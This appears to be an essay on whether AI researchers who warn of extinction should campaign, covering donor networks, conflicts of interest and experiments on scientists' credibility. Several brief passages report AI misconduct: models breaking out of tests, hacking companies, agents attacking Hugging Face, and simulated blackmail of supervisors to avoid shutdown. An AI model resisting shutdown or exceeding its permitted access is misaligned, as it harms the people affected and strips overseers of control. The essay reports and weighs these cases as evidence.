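Climate scientists had much the same argument in 2024, after Ulf Büntgen, a geographer at Cambridge, published a short comment in the journal *npj Climate Action*. He wrote that "scholars should not have a priori interests in the outcome of their studies", and worried about climate scientists becoming activists and activists pretending to be scientists. According to Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper, he thought some scholars selected information to suit their case or blamed too much on human-caused warming, and that this could damage the whole field's credibility. His objection was narrower than his opening suggests, since he also said he had "no problem with scholars taking public positions on climate issues".

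The replies were mostly hostile. In *Science is not value free*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, posting as Gavin (2024), asked whether a doctor working on a vaccine shouldn't want it to work. He thought that scientists who hide their values are vulnerable, because an opponent who discovers one political opinion can dismiss all their work. *The activism responsibility of climate scientists and the value of science-based activism* (2025) criticises Büntgen for never defining "science" or "activism". Malik, Ford and Hamidi (2026) go much further in *A critique of climate objectivity in the context of global injustice*, arguing that supposedly neutral advice often takes a side, for example when it relies on economic models that assume continued growth, and that scientists who stay silent in a crisis are complicit in it.

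Schmidt is right that scientists cannot help wanting some results more than others. In his own example, researchers who test vaccines hope that they will work. This is one reason why good trials do not tell doctors or patients who received the vaccine, and why a regulator rather than the inventor decides whether to approve it. AI researchers who campaign have few such safeguards. If silence is complicity, as Malik and colleagues argue, a scientist who only answers a minister's factual questions is complicit too, and governments would have to do without advisers whom both sides can trust.

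A commenter on Schmidt's post, signing as the climate physicist Tim Palmer, wrote that scientists make a value judgement when they say that emissions must fall, but not when they say that emissions must fall if people want to lower the risk of extreme weather and rising seas. An AI researcher can likewise say that a company must disconnect a model if it wants to be sure that the model cannot reach the internet, and leave the company or the government to decide whether that is worth the trouble. Palmer also claimed that some climate modellers hide errors in their models because they worry about weakening their political impact. He gave no examples, but if he is right, this is the damage that Büntgen feared.

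### What 47 climate scientists feared

Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, give a fuller picture of what scientists think, based on interviews with 47 people, 27 in the United States and 20 in the United Kingdom. The interviews took place between April and August 2018 and lasted an average of 70 minutes. Of the interviewees, 41 did climate research and the other six mainly helped climate scientists to communicate. The questions covered six themes, including what counts as advocacy, when it is acceptable and what rights scientists have as citizens. The researchers labelled the ideas in the transcripts line by line with 191 codes, then grouped the codes into a few underlying concerns.

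Interviewees feared that advocacy would bias science, or make people suspect bias, and that scientists would abuse their authority by speaking as experts on subjects they did not know. They worried especially about their colleagues' opinion, because colleagues decide whose research counts. One described a senior researcher who had publicly accused him and his friends of seeking fame. Many younger interviewees wanted to do more advocacy, but some planned to wait until they had established their reputations.

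This fear may be exaggerated. Garrard et al. (2016), in *Beyond advocacy*, found little evidence that advocacy harms a scientist's standing among academics, and thought the main danger was advocacy based on poor evidence. But their examples of eminent advocates include Jane Goodall and E. O. Wilson, whose reputations, like Hinton's, could withstand a lot of criticism. A postdoctoral researcher who joins a campaign against the companies that might employ her is taking a bigger risk.

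The interviewees drew the line between research and advocacy in different places. Many thought describing a danger was acceptable but telling people what to do about it was advocacy. Some drew the line at the limit of their own expertise. Others tried to separate what they said as scientists from what they said as citizens, but found that audiences ignored the difference. The interviewees considered asking for research money acceptable as long as it did not affect the results.

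None of these lines is easy to keep to. Messling and colleagues describe a scientist who briefs policymakers carefully and recommends nothing. When policy does not change, she assumes they misunderstood her and explains again, without considering that they may have understood and disagreed. AI researchers who keep giving parliaments the same briefing could easily make this mistake. Keeping quiet did not always help either, and one interviewee complained that people had taken his silence as support for the other side.

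The study can't show how common any of these views is, because the researchers chose interviewees deliberately and asked them to suggest others. Messling and van Eck have also taken a position on neutrality by co-writing one of the replies to Büntgen, although the study itself contains no judgment on whether advocacy is acceptable.

### Two objections to AI researchers in particular

The worry about expertise is stronger in AI than in climate science. People who train neural networks get better at it because they find out fairly quickly whether a network works, but nobody gets this kind of practice at forecasting human extinction.

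Suppose that extinction would require four things to happen in turn: companies build a far more capable model, it pursues goals they did not intend, people fail to stop it, and it finds a way to kill everyone. A researcher's technical knowledge lets her put the first two at 50% each, but she can only say that each of the last two lies between 1% and 50%. Multiplying the four gives a range from 0.0025% to 6.25%, so her highest estimate is 2,500 times her lowest even though she is an expert on half of the steps.

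Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median view in surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". In the 2023 survey, that figure came from a question about people failing to control AI, and it covered permanent loss of power as well as extinction. Another version of the question covered AI advances of any kind and produced a median of 5%, although the broader danger cannot be less likely than the narrower one. Different people answered the two versions, but if the group had known the answer, the wording would not have changed the result so easily. Economists or historians would not necessarily do better, but an AI researcher who offers a single number should explain how little of it comes from AI research.

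The other objection is that public claims have gone beyond the evidence. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* collected responses from British academics. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor at Sheffield, said that there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one", and that looking for risks which might never exist distracted from proven harms, such as inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing and job interviews. Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath was more cautious, noting that the statement gave no scenario in which eight billion people would die and saying that its writers should supply one. Martyn Thomas of Gresham College argued instead that it was prudent to treat such a disaster as a threat unless someone could prove it impossible.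 By that standard, many imaginary disasters would count as threats, so Cristianini's request seems fairer.

Since Sharkey made that remark, frontier models have broken out of tests and hacked into real companies, and in simulations some have tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down, as TVW reports. These cases are evidence that developers cannot always control their models, but people still disagree about whether they are also evidence about the risk of extinction.

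In 2019 Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that animals fight for survival and dominance because they evolved to, and that machines, which did not evolve, have no such drive unless someone builds it in. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reply, which is that a capable system might resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running. The blackmail simulations fit this reply better than they fit LeCun's argument, although a staged test is weak evidence of what a model would do elsewhere.

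LeCun, who has business interests of his own in AI, still considers the risk of an unstoppable takeover overblown. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will mediate everything people read and hear. This may be true, but it is a claim about politics and the media, and LeCun's expertise is in neural networks. The objection that Hinton has no special authority on how civilisation might end would apply equally to LeCun's views on who will control the news.

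Sceptics also struggle to meet the demand for published evidence. Swoboda and colleagues found that the case against existential risk appears mostly in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, and that hardly any academic work develops it in detail. They also found no evidence for the popular claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in these conclusions, but a sceptic could rebut the finding about academic work by citing papers that develop the case in detail.

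### Whether separation survives the argument from inductive risk

The most serious difficulty with separating research from advocacy is inductive risk, because deciding how much evidence is enough means deciding which mistake would be worse. Lee Foote, an ecologist at the University of Alberta, made a version of this point in a comment on a later essay by Lackey, noting that researchers make a value judgement even when they set the alpha level of a statistical test, the rate of false alarms they will tolerate.

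Suppose a company gives its model 100 chances to break out of a sealed test system, and it fails every time. The researcher can truthfully write that she found no evidence that the model can escape. She can also truthfully write that the escape rate could be as high as 3% per attempt, because a model with that rate would still fail 100 times in a row about one time in 20. If the model later made 10,000 similar attempts a day, a 3% rate would mean about 300 escapes a day. Most readers will remember whichever statement comes first, and her data don't determine which should come first.

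So a researcher cannot keep values out of her work completely, but she can put both sentences in the summary and let the minister decide how much risk to accept. Lackey asks only for this. He agrees that science is never free of values, and objects only when a scientist lets a policy preference shape the evidence. Heather Douglas's rule is that values must not take the place of evidence. The researcher would break it if she left out the 3% because she opposed regulation, and a campaigner would break it by quoting the 3% as if someone had measured it.

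Scientists who reassure the public are under the same obligation, although their advocacy is harder to notice. Someone who says that no pause is needed is defending the current policy, even if he seems to be asking for nothing. Lackey criticised scientists who signed petitions to keep a dam as well as those who wanted to remove it. In 2023 Sharkey said in one sentence that there was no evidence of an existential threat, which was a judgement about research, and that there was no threat at all, which a lack of evidence could not establish. He then said that "we desperately need to regulate AI", which is a policy demand. He declared "No vested interests" to the Science Media Centre. Christian Schroeder de Witt, an Oxford researcher who had called for AI safety and cybersecurity specialists to work together, declared that he was building an alliance to bring this about. His declaration told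 readers more about where he stood than Sharkey's did, even though no money was involved.

Some people will say that anyone who offers reassurance about extinction should need stronger evidence than anyone who warns of it, because a false reassurance would do far more harm than a false warning. But some sceptics think that false warnings would produce rules that favour the largest companies and leave them in control of AI, so they would ask for stronger evidence from the people who warn. Neither side can settle this by appealing to inductive risk, because they disagree about how likely and how bad each mistake would be.

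## The objection that money and networks shape the message

Some critics accept that scientists may campaign, but object that a few donors, and the organisations they fund, decide which scientists the public hears. Even if every researcher who warns of extinction is honest, the public could still get a distorted picture, because donors fund some honest opinions and not others.

People who agree about little else make this objection. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, thinks a rich movement has drawn attention away from those harms. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some AI safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety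 advocates* that safety groups saw the allegations as an attempt to intimidate them.

### How donors could decide who is heard

Suppose 100 young researchers are choosing what to work on, and 20 of them worry most about extinction. Donors offer fellowships in that subject, and 15 of the 20 stay in it. The other 80 worry more about problems such as biased software or lost jobs. There is much less money for work on those problems, and only 8 of the 80 stay in it. A journalist who later wants an expert on the dangers of AI has 23 people to call, and 15 of them will talk about extinction. The share who would do so has risen from 20% to 65% without anyone lying or changing their mind.

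The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on non-profits and grants to urge elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The people they supported found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. One of the biggest funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In September 2026 it was offering new AI safety organisations up to $20 million each, according to *Open Thread 451*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to effective altruism. The same post says that effective altruism "has lots of institutional money".

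The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offers Buterin Fellowships to build a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". According to the terms reprinted by Granted AI, a directory of grants, fellows who within two years join a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, even to work on safety, must give half of their gross pay to charity. Fellows must also confirm that they know FLI considers such jobs harmful on balance, though they need not agree. The donation requirement gives fellows less reason to please a future employer, but it also discourages them from taking jobs where they might learn that the companies are more careful than FLI thinks.

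Donors also pay for the places where people meet. Jaan Tallinn paid for the conference that led to FLI's 2015 letter. In Berkeley, the usual venue is Lighthaven, a converted hotel that Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* calls the clubhouse of the rationalist community. That community is a network of people interested in reasoning, and it overlaps with effective altruism. People who go to these events are more likely to hear about a job, join an advisory board or be asked to sign the next open letter. Journalists can then cite the board seat as a credential and find people to interview among the letter's signatories.

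Some of the money goes to journalists. The Tarbell Fellowship trains reporters and pays for them to work in major newsrooms, and the organisation that runs it also publishes Transformer. Fellows may be as independent as other reporters, but a newspaper that gets a free AI correspondent will probably print more about AI.

For years none of this did much to persuade the public. The Inquirer cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, in which people ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. Campaigners seem to have noticed this. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes an $8 million advertising campaign that FLI paid for. One advert asks whether children will grow up with human friends and teachers, and another tells viewers that "our hands built America". Neither quoted passage mentions extinction. FLI may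 well care about children and jobs too, but viewers could not tell from these lines what it was founded to prevent.

### What Ahmed and her co-authors found

Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors studied these links in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. To learn how people who work on AI safety build and maintain a community, they examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

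The study begins with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and ends up building language models at a technology company. She spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. At each step, the people who advise her share her assumptions. The study argues that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, and that the community's ideas reach governments and the media because its members work in so many places. Money from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, sped up this process in 2022. The community continued after the fund closed that year, when his exchange went bankrupt.

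*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws two further points from the study: the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and a fairly small group has an outsized influence on policy. The paper proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their materials and document their tests, so that outsiders could challenge their work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is friendlier to the field but makes a similar complaint. It suggests that when researchers who worry about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities, they escaped academia's bad habits but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

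The study convincingly describes how a belief could spread through a community for reasons other than evidence. But it deliberately does not examine other communities, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or any other young field. Particle physicists also train one another, attend the same conferences and share assumptions, but they can run experiments that prove the whole group wrong, and there is no such test for forecasts of extinction.

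### Gebru's version

In a Wired article in November 2022, Gebru argued that effective altruist donors had funded both the people who warn about powerful AI and the companies that build it, while leaving work on existing harms underfunded. One of her examples was an academic workshop that offered $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, more than she had seen in any discipline.

The first part of the objection is largely correct. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Open Philanthropy said when it made the grant that it wanted to influence how OpenAI approached safety. That may have been a good reason, but the same donor was still paying both to build the technology and to study its dangers.

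It is harder to show that this money displaced other work. If Moskovitz had never heard of AI risk, his foundation would probably have spent more on malaria, one of its other main causes, rather than on research into biased software. Gebru's case is stronger for people than for money, because a talented student can write only one doctoral thesis, and a large prize or fellowship may decide its subject.

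In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the ambition to build human-level AI back to several older movements, including eugenics. This history may explain why some people find the idea attractive, but it cannot show whether advanced AI is dangerous. Gebru's own research institute began with several million dollars from large American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, which have their own views about which harms matter. She would presumably say that she held her views before they funded her, and many of the scientists she criticises could say the same about their own funders.

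### The Stanford Review's investigation

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded in 1987, claimed to have found a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for slowing down AI. Its account begins in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Over the following weeks, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, two non-profits published a report on the attack, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that went viral. The account ends on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down and three rival chief executives endorsed him within hours.

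The paper documents many ties. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the employees' letter, and Encode receives money from FLI and from another of Tallinn's funds. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, had been a director of an effective altruist grant-maker. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack, test AI models and study how to control them. Each of the three researchers who wrote their report had worked at, or had a close link to, an organisation that the same donors support. The Review also counts forum accounts, marriages and former relationships, which are much weaker evidence.

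Some of its facts are wrong or misleading. It says that Tallinn leads FLI, but FLI lists Max Tegmark as chair and Tallinn as another director. It identifies Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, by a job at an institute whose founder it calls an effective altruist, and omits his years at OpenAI. That founder, Jason Crawford, is best known for promoting technological progress and has written about his disagreements with effective altruists. The Review also says that two congressmen accepted donations "from Anthropic". American companies may not donate directly to congressional candidates, and such lists usually combine donations from a company's employees and its political committee. The article contains no reply from anyone it names.

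The ties would be good evidence of a plot only if they would be surprising without one. If nine out of ten people qualified to investigate rogue AI agents had some connection to effective altruism, the chance that three picked at random would all have one would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The same assumption supports the milder objection, because a government looking for an investigator with no such connection would have few people to choose from.

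The Review has better evidence about Coxon. It reports that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his warning, and that Encode's chief lawyer and Daniel Kokotajlo were among the first three people to repost it. Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers, so they almost certainly didn't find the post by chance.

RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) relays a further report from Pirate Wires, a technology news site, that a communications firm that works with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) emailed on 9 September, the day after the post, to book an interview for Coxon. Two people with direct knowledge said the firm was working with him. Fox News asked him that day whether he had worked with any third parties, and he answered "Not at all". He told The Washington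 Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, and that about ten people in a group chat had helped spread it afterwards. The email is consistent with what he told the Post but hard to reconcile with his answer to Fox. Neither he nor the firm replied to Pirate Wires.

Coxon had evidently planned some publicity, as most people with an announcement do, but this doesn't show that anyone arranged his resignation or that he was insincere. RedState, which is hostile to him, notes that he left before his Anthropic shares vested and still held OpenAI shares, which a slowdown would probably make less valuable. However, Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups.

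### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

A clearer conflict of interest arose in California in 2024. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist, runs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored and helped to draft a state bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and submit to outside audits. On 19 July, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling safety tools that had launched three days earlier. Its tools seemed well suited to producing the data auditors would need. The article, by Sanjana Friedman, also reported that the Center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

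Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it had no position on the bill, did not design its products to meet the bill's audit requirements and would never become a compliance auditor. It added that Hendrycks had decided to give up his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune (2024) reported that he also announced the decision on X. California's legislature then passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it in September.

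Gray Swan's statement announces a decision but gives no date for the share transfer. Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, later wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in equity. This suggests that he went through with the transfer, which few people campaigning to get rich would do.

He nevertheless had a conflict of interest while he owned the shares. Even if Gray Swan never sold an audit, a law that made developers worry more about safety could have brought it customers. If the law had raised the company's value by 10%, a $20 million stake would have gained $2 million. Hendrycks had been more careful the year before, when he became a safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI. He told TIME that he had declined shares and taken a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest, and SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile for an AI conference in Singapore, reports the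 same terms.

### Sponsored videos

In September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist who makes popular science videos, said that the Center for AI Safety had offered to sponsor video makers. A sponsor might ask creators only to cover a subject, or to reach a particular conclusion. Viewers would mind the second much more, though most would want to know about either. On 8 October the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced three initiatives to mobilise creators and the music industry, but did not answer Hossenfelder.

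Other organisations have been more open about what they pay for. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invites applications from creators who already have a following, are "interested in raising awareness about AI safety and risk" and can explain problems such as misaligned goals or the power of big technology companies. FLI doesn't need to tell these creators what to say, because someone who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense is unlikely to apply or to get the money. One applicant on Manifund, a website where people pitch projects to donors, pays creators to make videos about AI. The applicant claimed to be in contact with more than 100 other creators but unable to afford their usual rates, and also claimed a partnership with the Center for AI Safety.

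MIRI took a looser approach in July 2026, when it paid part of the cost of a month at Lighthaven for nearly 60 creators. They lived there rent-free as long as they posted one short video a day. Transformer reports that the videos could be about anything that was not needlessly cruel or carelessly misinformed. Visitors included MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The creators kept control of their videos, but they spent the month among people who shared MIRI's worries, much like the imaginary student in Ahmed's study.

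Creators who campaign are not necessarily doing it for money. More than 60 of them lead Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow down AI, and many have published videos explaining why they joined, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. A creator with millions of subscribers can probably earn more from advertising phones. But viewers cannot know whether a creator is paid to campaign unless the creator discloses it.

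### What Bruce Schneier thought he had signed

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times and the BBC reported that experts were warning of extinction. Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023) said that, according to the statement, AI "poses an existential threat to humanity".

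Two days after the statement appeared, Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he thought it belonged with them as a danger worth taking seriously. He also thought governments could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

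The journalists' reading was reasonable, and Schneier accepted part of the blame. But the organisers had kept the statement to 22 words so that as many people as possible could agree with it, which also made it easy for people with different beliefs to sign. The Center for AI Safety checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. This confirmed who had signed, but not how they understood the statement. If the Center had also asked each person how likely extinction was, readers would have known how many agreed with Schneier.

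He quoted with approval *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a reply to the statement by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023). They were suspicious of the company leaders who had signed the statement, and argued that the rules those leaders wanted would strengthen their own position. People should be wary, they wrote, of anyone who wants to profit from fire and "be trusted as the firefighters". A university researcher's name on the same list could make the companies' case look more disinterested than it was.

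### Whether the money came first

Defenders of the field reply that donors responded to existing worry rather than creating it. In his 1995 textbook, long before effective altruism existed, Stuart Russell asked what would happen if AI succeeded. Musk says leading researchers persuaded him to give FLI his $10 million. The defence is less clearly true of people who entered the field after the fellowships existed. Surveys that compare researchers with and without such ties test it better than anecdotes do.

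They also point out that public funders neglected the subject, which fits the complaint in the 2014 *Independent* article that little research was done outside non-profits. When the US National Science Foundation opened a grant programme on the safety of machine-learning systems in 2023, Open Philanthropy paid part of the cost. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes a fund of more than $10 million, supported by AI developers and philanthropists. A university researcher who wants money to test AI models may therefore have to accept it from AI companies or from donors who fear the technology. Larger public grants would help, though ministers also favour some subjects over others.

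The companies have far more money than the campaigners. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla published a study of AI professors at four leading universities, and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They compared this with the tobacco industry's support for friendly scientists, but did not show that the money had changed anyone's findings. By 2025 technology executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into a political fund to support pro-AI candidates, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #62* from the Center for AI Safety, which opposes the fund. The Center and another non-profit each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023, according to a press report quoted on fromjason, a critic's personal website. That rate comes to about $400,000 a year each, and the industry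 fund was about 250 times that amount.

The same critic says that the Center lobbies for what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic want. SB 1047 doesn't fit this claim well, because OpenAI and Google opposed it. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which would make little sense if such talk were marketing. Big Technology agrees that the warnings are bad for business, since they encourage politicians to delay data centres and could spoil the companies' plans to go public. But a company can dislike strict rules and still prefer mild ones that smaller rivals would struggle to follow, so the charge may be fair for some proposals and not others.

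Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic, also has a financial interest. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, which is developing an alternative to language models. Strict rules on advanced AI could hurt the company, and it could gain if investors came to share his view that language models are a dead end. He was already making the same arguments in 2019, so the company cannot be the reason he started making them. If that defence holds for LeCun, it also holds for Russell, who was asking about the risks of AI before any donors were funding work on them.

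## Does advocacy cost a scientist credibility?

Many scientists avoid campaigning because they think it would damage their credibility. Since 2014, several research teams have tested this by showing people a fictional scientist, varying what the scientist says or does, and asking how competent and trustworthy the scientist seems. The answers measure perceived credibility, which may differ from a scientist's actual reliability.

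Losing credibility can mean several things. A viewer who watches an AI researcher argue on television for licensing AI companies may trust her less but think no worse of other AI researchers. He may even come to support licensing while disliking her. Her colleagues may decide that she is no longer a serious scientist, which a survey of viewers would not detect. Most experiments mainly measure what participants think of the speaker.

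The public is divided on whether scientists should take part in policy debates. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) cites an American survey in which 51% of respondents said that scientists should take an active role, with support at 67% among Democrats but only 35% among Republicans. In an international survey, 54% supported advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed it. However, people who support advocacy in general may still object to what a particular scientist says, and only experiments can show how they react.

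### A climate scientist on Facebook

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017. According to Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 American adults read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist, and then one of six Facebook posts by him. In the mildest, Wilson reported that atmospheric carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. In three others he described the risks of climate change, weighed up two policies, or urged people to act without saying how. In the last two he called for limits on power-plant emissions or for more nuclear power stations.

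Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for nuclear power, and Eos reports that the drop was slight. The researchers suggested that readers might have suspected him of using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear power, which just over half of Americans opposed at the time. If so, readers objected to the policy rather than to a scientist recommending one.

The study tested advocacy under conditions favourable to the scientist. According to a co-author's article in The Conversation, participants saw Wilson promote an interview he had given, but not the interview itself, and they rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Wilson was also an older white man, which may have given him more freedom to speak than a woman or a non-white scientist. Conservatives found him less credible than other people did, whether or not he advocated anything. *Public may be more accepting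 of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner, in a commentary published with the study, warned colleagues not to treat it as "a green light" to say anything they liked.

### Unpopular proposals

*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), by some of the same researchers, then tested whether unpopular proposals were the problem. In late 2015 the team showed 2,453 American adults part of a newspaper article by Dr Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger. Another added a mild proposal, such as signs about hand-washing, and a third added a bolder one, such as compulsory flu jabs for everyone. Participants rated Wilson from 1 to 8 on nine qualities, including expertise, honesty and concern for society.

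The mild proposals never significantly reduced Wilson's credibility. Proposing tax rebates for solar panels raised it by 0.29 points and proposing severe weather alerts raised it by 0.28, compared with making no proposal. The bolder proposals had mixed results: calling for compulsory flu jabs lowered his credibility by 0.38 points, but calling for limits on building near the coast raised it by 0.26. The effects for marijuana and climate change were too small to distinguish from chance.

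Beall and colleagues concluded that the topic and the particular proposal seemed to matter more than how controversial the proposal was. Their own figures leave room for doubt. Before the experiment, they had asked a separate group of 202 people how controversial each proposal was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Listed from most to least controversial, the four bolder proposals also run from the largest loss of credibility to the largest gain:

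| Topic of the bolder proposal | How controversial it seemed (1–5) | Change in Wilson's credibility (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | 4.10 | −0.38 |
| Climate change | 3.82 | +0.01 |
| Marijuana | 3.50 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | 3.17 | +0.26 |

Four results would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, so the evidence for a pattern is weak. If the pattern is real, an AI researcher would risk little credibility by proposing a register of incidents and much more by proposing a worldwide shutdown.

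Participants who thought Wilson wanted to promote himself rated him less credible on every topic. Those who thought he wanted to persuade people rated him no less credible, and on two topics slightly more so. This suggests that audiences don't mind advocacy itself and care more about whom it serves. However, people who already disliked Wilson may have assumed he had selfish motives. The credibility scale was also faulty, with eight buttons but labels from 1 to 7. All participants saw the same scale, so the comparisons between them probably still hold.

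### Expressing hope or fear

Scientists who campaign on AI often talk about their feelings, as Hinton and Bengio have done. *Narratives of hope and concern?* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025) tested whether such talk makes a climate scientist less credible. It showed 882 American adults a blog post in which a Professor Wilson was hopeful, frightened or neutral about the future. He also either gave statistics on heat waves or told a story about one that closed his children's school.

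On a scale from 1 to 7, the hopeful professor scored 5.02 for credibility, the frightened one 5.01 and the neutral one 4.86, differences small enough to be chance. The story and the statistics both scored 4.97. Emotion made a difference only when Wilson told the story. He then scored 5.18 if he was hopeful and 4.70 if he was neutral, perhaps because it seems odd for a father to show no feeling when he describes his children's school closing in the heat.

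The study advises scientists who give statistics to remain neutral, but its evidence for this is weaker. When Wilson gave statistics, his tone made no significant difference to his credibility, but readers of the hopeful version were less willing to act on climate change than readers of the neutral one. In this experiment, at least, admitting to fear did Wilson no measurable harm.

### Protest and arrest

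Experiments by Thürmer and colleagues found clearer harm to credibility. In the first, 491 Americans each read about two environmental scientists. One gave talks and interviews, and the other belonged to activist groups, went to rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65. They also found the activist slightly more hypocritical, but no less moral or friendly.

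The activist scientist's average competence rating was 0.21 points lower than the other scientist's. A gap of that size would result if 21 out of 100 people rated the activist one point lower and the other 79 rated both scientists equally. Individual ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1.45 points, so the gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect. If someone picked one rating of each scientist at random, the activist's would be lower about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if activism made no difference. The activist's average was still well above 4, the middle of the scale.

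Kotcher's experiment could easily have missed an effect of this size. If Kotcher divided the participants evenly, about 206 people read each post. A comparison between two groups that size would detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations only about one time in three. The results therefore rule out a large loss of credibility from most kinds of advocacy, but not a small one.

The second experiment, in September 2025, had 636 participants and a more extreme activist, a scientist whom police had recently arrested for trying to block trains carrying plastic goods or gas. The comparison scientist taught classes and organised lectures. Participants rated the activist's expertise 0.82 points lower on a seven-point scale, or 0.63 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen rating of the activist would be lower than a randomly chosen rating of the comparison scientist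 about 67% of the time. Confidence in the scientist's findings, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 8.15 for the comparison scientist and 6.71 for the activist.

Confidence in the findings fell by 0.78 points among people who called themselves activists, compared with 1.81 among everyone else. A scientist who judges public opinion by how a friendly audience reacts will therefore underestimate the loss of credibility.

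The descriptions of the scientists may have exaggerated these effects. The activist in the first experiment also said, "I don't see a strong divide between my research world and my activist world", while the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". Readers may have rated the activist lower for admitting to mixing politics with research, rather than for going to rallies. In the second experiment, the comparison scientist answered questions with "evidence-based information", which is a reason to think someone competent. A fairer test would describe both scientists' research in the same way and change only what they did outside work.

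The choice of comparison can also hide a loss of credibility. Thürmer and colleagues took their description of the arrested activist from Friedman (2024), an experiment with college students that found no such loss. Friedman's students gave the activist 6.11 out of 10, slightly less than the 6.71 in the newer experiment. But Friedman compared disruptive activism with milder public engagement, not with staying out of campaigns altogether. The Psychologist adds that Friedman's scientist had a man's name, and that the same behaviour might make a woman seem arrogant or incompetent. Thürmer and colleagues described both male and female scientists, and in their first experiment reported no significant difference between them.

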